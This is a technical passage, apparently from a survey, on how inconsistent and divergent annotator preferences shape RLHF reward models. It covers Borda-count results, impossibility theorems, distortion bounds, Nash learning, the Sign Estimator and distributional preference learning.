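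The cleanest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, including one annotator's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello". They classified 14 as constructed preferences, including scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Someone could see that reply as balanced or evasive. Four were artifacts, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question. They attributed the last case to a genuine but unsettled view.

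These labels are the researchers' interpretations. They called conflicting scores for greetings non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about a greeting, so all 18 generic exchanges unsurprisingly ended up in that category. Annotators may instead have scored each answer relative to the others on the screen. The same greeting might then get 100 beside poor replies and 50 beside better ones, even if the annotator's ranking never changed. The 44 cases also exclude everyone who gave similar scores twice, so they can't be used to estimate how common inconsistency is.

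### What happens when developers remove inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency also biases pooled judgments of harm. They measured inconsistency differently. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and each theme with at least five requests, the researchers calculated the ratio between the variance of the person's ratings within the theme and the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings within a theme were no more alike than ratings picked at random.

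The half of annotators with lower ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points, because that average lies midway between the two halves. In their abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues instead give the full 13.2 points as the shift from filtering out inconsistent annotators.

The researchers then simulated small groups of annotators by repeatedly drawing five people for each request and counting it as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The researchers report that filtering changes 18.6% of verdicts, but 17 requests would be 11% if the simulation covered all 150. The 18.6% may combine the two counts,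 since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, or it may be based on a smaller set of requests.

A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people would repeat their ratings. Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and serious requests. Suppose one person rates a question about preventing self-harm at 5 and a request for self-harm methods at 95, while another rates both at 90 because the subject alarms them. The first person's ratings vary more within the theme, which tends to raise their ratio, but they might give the same ratings next week. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove people with stable, more permissive views who consider the details of each request.

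Some differences in permissiveness seem to correlate with lasting traits. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, although demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether age, gender, education, politics, psychological measures and other traits predicted the inconsistency ratio, and found no effect large enough to help developers screen annotators in advance. In their PluriHarms model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation in the ratio that these traits did not explain, and differences between annotators accounted for only about a tenth. Developers may therefore gain more from improving questions on difficult themes than from removing annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting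 annotators would improve a reward model.

### Choices that people don't recognise

People often don't notice when someone attributes the opposite choice to them, an effect called choice blindness. In the original experiment, researchers secretly swapped the faces that people had chosen, and participants missed 87% of the swaps. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with AI answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset. For four of the pairs, Wu used the next page to present the rejected answer as the one they had selected and ask why it was better.

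Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One person chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star but, after the swap, praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

Wu changed the display after people had chosen, whereas ordinary annotation records the choice itself, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of training labels are wrong. The page also showed only one answer, which made the swap harder to spot. In 35% of the swaps, people's explanations matched the answer they had originally chosen, so some remembered their reasons without noticing the switch. In 21%, they matched the substitute. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence of a settled preference, which matters for datasets such as Community Alignment that ask people to explain their choices.

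Wu also tested AI judges. Nine of 15 models almost always objected when Wu falsely told them they had chosen the other answer. But when Wu correctly identified their choice and urged them to reconsider, the median model switched in 91% of cases.

To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in HH and trained reward models on the result. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average reward gap between winning and losing answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved when 33% were wrong. Accuracy changed much less. For the smaller model, reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5.

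The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern. If 88% of annotators choose A and a developer accidentally reverses 30% of the labels at random, A's share falls to 0.88 × 0.7 + 0.12 × 0.3 = 65%. The fitted reward difference falls from 2 to 0.63, but A still has the higher reward. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy would give A 65% of the time instead of 88%.

Real reward models also make more ranking mistakes as labels get worse. Wu used each model to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The advantage over a random pick shrank as label errors increased, and it disappeared when half the labels were wrong, at which point they contained no information.

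Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps did far more damage than reversing those on the 30% with the largest. This could matter if people are least consistent on close comparisons, as the three-day repeat test suggests. But Wu reversed every label in each set, while someone with no preference would reverse only about half.

### Annotators under strain

Random wavering averages out over many judgments, but a shift in one direction does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained stress may favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose 20% of judgments come from annotators under such stress, and the stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer. The pooled preference then moves by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points, for example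 from 50% to 53%, however many judgments the developer collects. This adds 0.12 to the comforting answer's reward, which raises its odds by 13% with β = 1 and more than triples them with β = 0.1.

These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis with a plan for auditing it, and have no direct evidence that stress has changed preference data. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, which can involve long exposure to violent or abusive material.

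One hypothesis is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows as they read more conversations about distress. Only companies with records of individual annotators could check this directly. Outsiders could test whether models are unusually validating in conversations about distress but not in others, though this would be weaker evidence because a company might have designed its model to behave this way. The hypothesis would lose support if annotators' choices stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions. Giving annotators the same comparison at the start and end of a shift would be a more direct test.

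### Whether better noise models are enough

A reward model could account for inconsistent answers by including a reliability score for each annotator and a noise level for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but argue that they fail to distinguish responses that need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information about a person's values, while a constructed preference contains some if the wording stays fixed. They also argue that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean in one direction. The inconsistent annotators in their study seem to make such errors, giving more permissive ratings.

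The argument about direction is weaker, because their ratio may have selected people with stable permissive views, and a noise model can include a bias term. The need for different treatments is a better argument, but it depends more on the data than on the model, because even a very flexible noise model can't distinguish the two versions of the 60–40 split without repeated questions.

Asking annotators to judge some items twice can be cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them (500 judgments) would add $250. They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items between repeats so that people don't just remember their answer. If annotators truly gave the same answer 68% of the time, 500 repeats would estimate that rate for the whole dataset to within about 4 percentage points. With 20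 repeats, one annotator's score could easily fall between about 50% and 90%, which is too imprecise to justify excluding most individuals.

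## What a single reward learned from pooled comparisons represents

When annotators differ, no single reward function can reproduce all their choices, so standard training produces a compromise. With only two answers, the difference in their rewards matches the overall split in annotators' choices, but with three or more, an answer's reward depends on how often annotators choose it over each of the others.

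### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what the compromise is. It uses the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In anonymous comparisons, this includes who the annotator is, their mood and what they take "helpful" to mean. Differences between annotators and inconsistency within one annotator therefore affect the fit in the same way, by changing the share of comparisons that an answer wins.

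Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any reward. Shirali and colleagues show that the implicit reward in DPO follows the same ranking.

The proof looks at the point where the fit can't improve any further. For the Bradley-Terry loss, this is where each answer's predicted wins add up to its recorded wins:

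Σ σ(r(A) − r(C)) = Σ p(A, C), summed over every other answer C

Here p(A, C) is the share of comparisons in which annotators choose A over C. If A has a higher reward than B, the model predicts more total wins for A than for B. Since the predicted totals equal the recorded totals, A must also have won more comparisons than B. The fit only has to match the totals, so it can be wrong about individual pairs.

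Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which this matters. The population has three parts, and each person always chooses the answer with the higher reward.

| Share of people | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average reward | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A has by far the highest average reward, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the other answers. But B beats C 90% of the time and loses to A 60%, so B's Borda count is 65% and A's is 60%. The fitted rewards are about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C, so the reward model predicts that 46% of people will choose A over B, although 60% do.

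When people choose consistently, an answer's Borda count is also the average share of the other answers that people rank below it. Someone who ranks A first contributes a share of 100% to A's average, whether A is slightly or vastly better than the rest.

### A minority with a lot at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else.

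Suppose the reward for showing the information is −1 for 80% of users and +10 for the other 20%, and the reward for leaving it out is 0 for everyone. The average reward for showing it is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2. If everyone always chooses what they prefer, the information is rejected in 80% of comparisons, and the learned reward for showing it is −1.39. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, a chatbot trained on the learned reward would show the information 20% of the time, while one trained on the average reward would show it 77% of the time.

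Inconsistency makes the result less extreme. Under the Bradley-Terry model, high-income students lose so little from the information that they still choose it 27% of the time, while low-income students almost always choose it. The information then wins 41.5% of comparisons, and its learned reward is −0.34. The choices of people with weak preferences partly cancel out, so the pooled data contain some evidence of how strongly people feel, but not enough to change the winner in this case.

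A method that gave more weight to strong preferences would help the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also prove that the Borda count and the average reward rank answers identically under a condition on how much each person's reward for an answer differs from the average. These differences must be independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer, with some probability of small gaps between them. The financial-aid example breaks the condition because everyone gives the same reward to leaving the information out, while their rewards for showing it vary widely.

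Random wavering can satisfy this condition if it is about equally strong for every answer. Stable differences between people often violate it. For example, a religious reply to a grieving user will probably divide people more than a bland one, and someone who likes one religious reply is likely to like another.

### Middling answers and the choice of alternatives

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally common types of user differ on how long a summary should be. The first strongly prefers long summaries, the second strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones.

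| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium-length summaries have the lowest average reward, and no type of user strongly favours them. They still have the highest Borda count because users who want long summaries prefer medium to short, and users who want short summaries prefer medium to long, so medium wins comparisons in both groups.

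Under the Bradley-Terry model, medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons and each of the others wins 49.8%, so medium's reward is only 0.01 higher. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy would write a medium summary 34% of the time, whereas the policy that is best for the average reward would do so 26% of the time. If the drift penalty were weak enough, the trained policy would write medium summaries almost every time. If people always chose the summary they preferred, medium would win 67% of its comparisons and each of the others would win 42%.

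A second example shows that the winner can depend on which answers a developer samples. Two user types are equally common. The first gives A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average reward, at 5, followed by A with 4.5 and C with 4. In direct comparisons, B beats A 50.2% of the time, A beats C 57.5% of the time, and B beats C 52.0% of the time. Comparisons with C therefore favor A over B.

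If 2% of the sampled answers are C and the rest are split equally between A and B, standard training ranks B first. If 4% are C, it ranks A first. More data doesn't help, because the fit is already exact in both cases. Changing the mix of answers in the training data reverses the ranking, even though the average rewards and what people want stay the same.

The winner also depends on how consistently people choose. With equal sampling, A comes first. If people's choices become noisier, as though every reward difference were half as large, B comes first again.

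Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effects in a Pew Research Center survey. In it, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four options that ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues treated Republican leaners (45%), Democratic leaners (48%) and everyone else (7%) as three user types. They inferred each type's reward for an option from how often its members chose that option.

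The third option, one step above "not at all likely", had the highest Borda count, although it was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between options changed which one had the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

The case uses real opinions but not real training data. Respondents described their own plans rather than choosing an answer for everybody, and each person picked one option from four. The rewards also depend on the assumed choice model and on treating people with the same political leaning as alike. The case is better evidence that a realistic spread of opinion can produce these reversals than that the reversals are common in AI training.

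### When majorities form a cycle

In the earlier cycle of three people, each person had a consistent ranking but the majorities contradicted one another. Every answer won half its comparisons, so the Borda count was a three-way tie. Groups of unequal size break the tie:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C |
| 35% | B, C, A |
| 25% | C, A, B |

If 65% of a population prefers A to B, 75% prefers B to C, and 60% prefers C to A, the Borda counts are 55% for B, 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. A policy trained on these comparisons would favour B, even though almost two thirds of the population prefers A to B.

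If the developer chose A instead, 60% would still prefer C. For any single answer the developer picks, a majority would prefer a particular alternative. The learned rewards can't represent this, because they always rank the answers from best to worst.

### The incentive to misreport

If training works like an election, annotators may have reasons to vote tactically. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that tactical voting is a known weakness of the Borda count. Suppose 100 annotators all rank answer C last, but 51 prefer A to B and 49 prefer B to A. If they answer honestly, A has a Borda count of 75.5% and B has 74.5%, so A comes first.

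Now suppose three of B's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to A. A's share against C falls from 100% to 97%, and its Borda count falls to 74%. B now comes first, although no one lied about whether they prefer A or B.

This is harder in practice because annotators usually see isolated pairs and may not know which answers are close rivals. An organised group that wanted a model to favour a particular view would have a clearer target. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a defence called the Median-of-MLEs, which limits how much an annotator can gain by lying. It fits rewards to each annotator's comparisons separately and takes a median, so a few extreme annotators can't pull the result far. The method requires a record of who made each comparison.

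### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Standard training doesn't recover the average reward, and in general no other method can recover it from the same data, because populations with different average rewards can choose an option equally often. In the financial-aid population, with Bradley-Terry choices, people choose the information in 41.5% of comparisons, and its average reward is +1.2. In a second population, where the information has a reward of −0.34 for everybody, people also choose it in 41.5% of comparisons.

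A developer should show the information to the first population and leave it out for the second. Anonymous comparisons from the two populations look the same, however many the developer collects, so a method that makes the right decision for one population must make the wrong decision for the other.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who always choose the answer they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any choice rule in which the probability of choosing an answer changes continuously with the reward difference. Their main proof scales up some people's rewards while adding people who are indifferent between the answers.

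Suppose everyone's reward for A is 1 higher than their reward for B. If we multiply these rewards by 10 and add indifferent people until the original group is a tenth of the population, the average advantage of A is still 0.1 × 10 = 1. But nine tenths of the population now choose at random, so even if the rest always choose A, it is chosen only 55% of the time. The table repeats this with larger factors.

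| Scaling factor | People who care | Average advantage of A | Comparisons won by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 50.05% |

If everyone had started by preferring B by 1, the same steps would raise A's share from 27% towards 50%. The data from both populations end up looking like coin flips, although A is better on average in one and B in the other.

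Suppose a method identifies the better answer more than half the time, given enough comparisons. The number of comparisons it needs can depend on the average rewards, but not on how those rewards are spread across people, because the developer doesn't know that. For any such number, a large enough scaling factor makes the two populations practically indistinguishable. The method then gives nearly the same output for both, so it can't beat chance on both. With three answers there are six possible rankings, and no method can guarantee finding the right one more than one time in six.

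The proof relies on extreme populations, such as the one in the last row, where one person in 1,000 has a reward difference of 1,000 and everyone else is indifferent. But the problem isn't limited to extreme cases, because the two financial-aid populations produce identical data with much smaller numbers.

The financial-aid example also shows how hard average reward is to measure. Showing the information is better on average only if the low-income students gain more than 4 units of reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, students who gain that much would choose it more than 98.2% of the time. Even with a record of who made each choice, a developer would have to distinguish a choice rate of 98% from one of 99.9%. A person who always picks the same answer may also be decisive rather than deeply affected by the outcome.

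Shirali and colleagues prove a matching result for the variance of rewards, which measures how widely people differ. The variance helps explain the gap between the pooled data and the average reward. If everyone were alike, an average reward of +1.2 would mean that the information wins 77% of comparisons, but it wins 41.5% because people differ so much. A developer who knew the variance could partly correct for this gap.

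The result covers M-estimators, a broad class of methods that choose the estimate with the lowest total loss over the data. The class includes maximum likelihood, which standard reward models use. With enough anonymous data, the total loss depends on the population only through the share of comparisons that each answer wins. The variance of the reward difference is 19.4 in the first financial-aid population and 0 in the second. But the answer that gives the information wins 41.5% of comparisons in both populations, so the estimator has to return the same variance for each.

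Both limits apply when the data don't record who made each comparison. Several comparisons from the same person can provide some of the missing information, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many a developer would need to recover the ranking by average reward.

### How much average reward a method can lose

Even if no method can always find the answer with the highest average reward, methods may differ in how far they fall short. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) limit each person's reward for an answer to between 0 and 1, which rules out the huge differences used in the scaling proof. They assume that a person chooses A over B with probability σ(s × (reward of A − reward of B)), where s sets how consistently people choose. At s = 4.6, a person picks the worst possible answer over the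 best possible one 1% of the time.

A method's distortion is the highest achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the policy that the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that people might get only half the average reward they could have had. The table gives the bounds for large s and unlimited data.

| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | Limited drift |
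|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about s, growing no faster than s² | Can grow exponentially with s |

At s = 4.6, the exact bound in the first two rows is 2.34, which guarantees about 43% of the best possible average reward. Gölz and colleagues call this bound "quite reasonable" for a worst case. The upper bound for RLHF without a drift limit is 2.34 squared, or about 5.5, which guarantees only 18%.

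To prove that no method can do better than 2.34, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose best answer can't be identified from comparisons. Suppose 2.3% of people give A a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, while the rest give A 0 and every other answer 0.01. The minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority chooses the other answer only slightly more than half the time, so A wins half its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly, so the data don't distinguish A from the other answers, even though its average reward is 2.3 times that of any of them.

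### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback addresses this limit by replacing the single reward per answer with a preference model. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, this model takes two answers and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first. It can represent a cycle. Developers then look for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy.

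The name comes from game theory, where a Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices such that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Here, two players each choose a policy and try to win as many comparisons as possible. In the 40–35–25 cycle, with no penalty for drift, the equilibrium policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. This policy wins half the time against an opponent that always gives A, always gives B or always gives C, counting identical answers as half a win. A policy that always gave B, the Borda winner, would lose 65% of its comparisons with A.

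*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that preferences between policies can form a cycle even when people agree about individual answers. Suppose answers have qualities from 1 to 9 and everyone prefers the higher number. One policy gives answers of quality 2, 4 and 9 equally often, another gives 1, 6 and 8, and a third gives 3, 5 and 7. All three have an average quality of 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in 5 of 9 comparisons.

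Winning comparisons is therefore a different goal from earning a high average reward, but the two are connected. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against any opponent, including the policy with the highest average reward. Gölz and colleagues show that a policy with a much lower average reward couldn't do this, because limiting the rewards also limits how far win rates and average rewards can diverge. The largest possible divergence is the factor of 2.34 at s = 4.6.

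A policy that meets this worst-case guarantee can still leave a minority badly off. In the financial-aid example, leaving the information out wins 58.5% of comparisons, so with no drift penalty the Nash policy never shows it. On a scale from 0 to 1, with s = 10, showing the information has an average reward of 0.20 and leaving it out has 0.08. The ratio is 2.5, well within the guarantee of about 5 for that value of s. The ratio depends on each person's zero point, which we can't learn from comparisons.

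### Why limited drift can hurt RLHF

Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF does worst when the answers in the training comparisons differ from those the starting model tends to give. Suppose 96% of people give answers A, B and C rewards of 0.22, 0 and 1, and the other 4% give them 0, 1 and 0. With s = 4.6, about 70% of people would choose A over B. But nearly every comparison in the data is between C and either A or B. B beats C 4.9% of the time, mostly because 4% of people strongly prefer it, while A beats C 4.6% of the time. RLHF therefore gives B a higher reward than A.

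This matters only if the policy can't move to C, the most popular answer. Suppose the starting model almost never produces C, and the limit on drift keeps it that way. That leaves A and B, and training makes the policy produce B. A's average reward is 0.21 and B's is 0.04, so people get about a fifth of what A would have given them. The gap grows exponentially as s rises. If the developer can also choose which answers to pair with each other, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

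Developers often compare answers that come from the model they are training, which would avoid such a mismatch. Gölz and colleagues don't establish how bad RLHF can be in that case, only that its distortion can be at least about s, twice the best possible. Their results therefore show that Nash learning has a better guarantee, but not that it produces a higher average reward on ordinary data.

They extend the warning to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The leaderboard fits one Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, so its ranking has the same weaknesses as a reward model. It also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and the opponents a model faces can affect its rank.

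An average over the whole population can also hide poor results for one part of it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the best possible distortion guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups at once without requiring much more data and computation.

### The Sign Estimator

Another response is to keep a single reward but change how training fits it. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) first analyze standard training. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the feature differences between paired answers follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, standard training learns a weighted average of people's preferences, with less weight on people whose choices are more predictable.

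Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that a person's total influence levels off as their preferences get stronger, because their weight falls but multiplies a larger preference. Someone whose reward differences are typically around 10 has only about twice the influence of someone whose differences are around 1. This fits the Borda count, in which a strong preference can't count for more than a full vote. The paper's own conclusion, that training ignores the most decisive people in the limit, is stronger than the formula implies.

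The usual loss depends on the probability the reward model gave to each choice. The Sign Estimator instead counts how many comparisons the model ranks the wrong way round. This trains the model to rank each pair as the majority does, whatever the size of the majority. Ordinary training algorithms can't minimize this count directly, because a small change in a reward usually leaves it the same, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that gets steeper during training. The estimator needs no information about annotators.

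The method recovers the ranking by average reward if people's preferences are symmetric around the average. This means that for each person who favours A over B by some amount more than average, another favours A by the same amount less than average. If A and B have equal average rewards, each person who prefers A is balanced by someone who prefers B equally strongly, and the comparisons split 50–50. Raising A's average reward shifts the split in A's favour, so the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average.

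The method also recovers the relative sizes of the average rewards, though not their overall scale, if the data include close comparisons that vary in every combination of features. As before, rewards must be weighted sums of features. The missing scale isn't a serious problem, since a developer can compensate by adjusting β. But the method needs a lot of data. Under the guarantee, halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons.

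The table shows which answer each method would favour in the examples so far, with unlimited data, equal sampling and no penalty for drift.

| Example | Highest average reward | RLHF and DPO | Nash learning | Sign Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial aid | Show it | Leave it out | Leave it out | Leave it out |
| Summary length | Short or long | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Population split 60–30–10 | A | B | A | A |
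| Two types, three answers | B | A | B | B |
| Cycle split 40–35–25 | Depends on the rewards | B | A mixture | A |

Nash learning and the Sign Estimator do better than standard training when majorities agree with the average reward. When a majority with weak preferences outvotes a minority with strong ones, both methods favor the same option as standard training. Aouad and colleagues introduce the problem with such a case, in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. Their method would also favor the option the 70% prefer, because these preferences aren't symmetric.

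The researchers tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people. For each one, they gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of a real person's survey answers and had it estimate how likely that person was to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a reward function to each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. The reward from standard training ranked about 12% of pairs differently from this average, compared with 8% for the Sign Estimator. The Sign Estimator also beat a method that sorted people into two, three or five types, even though that method used information about which comparisons came from the same person.

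The simulated preferences weren't forced to be symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumptions. But one language model produced all the preferences, and two simulated people differed by only about 10 percentage points on a typical pair. Real users may differ more, and less symmetrically. The version of *The Sign Estimator* presented at ICML in 2026 also includes tests on real feedback datasets, where the method predicted preferences more accurately than standard training. But accurate predictions don't show that a method has found the average reward, because populations with opposite averages can make the same choices.

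## Reward models that represent disagreement as a distribution

If 5 of 10 annotators choose answer A over answer B, the share of the population that would choose A could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. Collecting more judgments would narrow this range. If 5,000 of 10,000 choose A, the share is between 49% and 51%, and more judgments will only confirm that the population is evenly split. Statisticians call the doubt that comes from a small sample epistemic uncertainty, and the variation that remains however much data they collect aleatoric uncertainty.

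If judgments are split evenly between answers A and B, a standard reward model gives both the same reward, whether it learned from 10 judgments or 10,000. It would do the same if everybody found the answers equally good, or if half the population loved A and the other half hated it. Several methods try to preserve these distinctions by learning a distribution of rewards.

### Distributional preference learning

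In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, the reward model gives each answer a range of possible rewards. The spread represents the effect of hidden context, such as the annotator's identity. It doesn't measure uncertainty from scarce data, so a narrow spread doesn't mean the model has seen enough judgments.

The mean-and-variance version gives each answer a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean m and a standard deviation s. The chance that A beats B is then:

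P(A beats B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ turns any number into a probability, much as the logistic function does in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss for one comparison is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. Suppose A has a mean of 2, and B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Standard deviation of A | Predicted chance of A | Loss if the annotator chooses A | Loss if the annotator chooses B |
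|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.08 | 2.54 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.46 | 0.99 |

If annotators choose A 63% of the time, the wide spread has the lower average loss. The model could fit this pair equally well by keeping A's spread at 0.5 and lowering its mean to 1.23, but the two solutions predict different results when A is compared with other answers. Against a poor answer with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the wide version of A wins 84% of the time and the narrow version wins 99.9%. The model therefore learns a wide spread when an answer's win rates stay closer to 50% than its average quality would suggest.

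The categorical version replaces the bell curve with a fixed list of possible rewards and learns a probability for each. The experiments use ten evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1. The chance that A beats B is the probability that A's reward is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. If A has a 60% chance of a reward of 1 and a 40% chance of a reward of 0, while B's reward is always 0.5, A wins 60% of the time. This version can represent an answer that people either love or hate, which a bell curve cannot do because it has only one peak.

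To measure how much of the variation in rewards the visible text explains, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt a statistic from regression:

r² = variance of the answers' means / (variance of the answers' means + average variance within an answer)

If the variance of the mean scores across answers is 4 and the average variance within an answer is 1, r² is 0.8, and under the model hidden context accounts for the remaining 20% of the variance.

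The first test of distributional preference learning used simulated answers numbered from 0 to 1. An answer below 0.8 gave everyone a reward equal to its number. An answer at 0.8 or above gave half the population a reward of twice its number and the other half nothing. The average reward therefore rose steadily with the number, but answer 0.7 had a Borda count of 80% and answer 0.9 only 50%, so standard training ranked 0.7 higher. Distributional preference learning correctly predicted a wide spread of rewards for the answers above 0.8.

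### An experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness

The main experiment used Anthropic's HH dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues mixed the two kinds without giving the reward model the criterion used for each pair. At first the models could predict the criterion from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

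In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness data and 0.77 on harmlessness data, but fell to 0.53 on the mixture. The corresponding values in the categorical version were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The measure detected the conflict, although the researchers had deliberately made that conflict large.

They then collected 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had a safe reply and a harmful one. In one example, the user asked for a Wikipedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The standard reward model scored the article higher than the refusal. The distributional model also gave the article a higher mean score, but with a wider spread.

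A developer can use the spread by scoring each answer at a low quantile of its distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1% quantile, the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below. For a bell curve, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. In the example with the means of 2 and 1, the wide version of A scores −4.98 and B scores −0.16, so B ranks higher. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

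| Reward model and scoring | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by low quantile | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
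| Categorical, by low quantile | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical model with low-quantile scoring gave the higher score to 25 harmful replies, compared with 47 for the standard model trained on mixed data, and its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. With mean scores, both distributional models gave harmful replies the higher score more often than the standard model did, so the whole benefit came from the scoring rule. The reward models were versions of Llama 2, and they only scored replies written by older chatbots. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the low-quantile scores, so the experiment is early evidence that the idea can work, but little evidence of how current chatbots would respond to jailbreaks.

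### How far to trust the estimated spread

Shirali and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of methods, anonymous comparisons can't reveal how much people's rewards vary. Their proof covers every possible population. Distributional preference learning can still give every answer a variance because it considers only populations that fit its assumptions, which are that each answer's distribution has a particular shape and that a person's rewards for two answers are unrelated.

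Both assumptions can fail. Suppose half of users like religious replies to a grieving person, half dislike them, and everyone agrees that religious reply A is slightly better written than religious reply B. Annotators will always choose A. If the model gives both replies a wide spread, it will predict close to a 50–50 split, because it ignores that a person who likes one reply tends to like the other. To fit this pair, it has to narrow the spreads, even though both replies divide users sharply.

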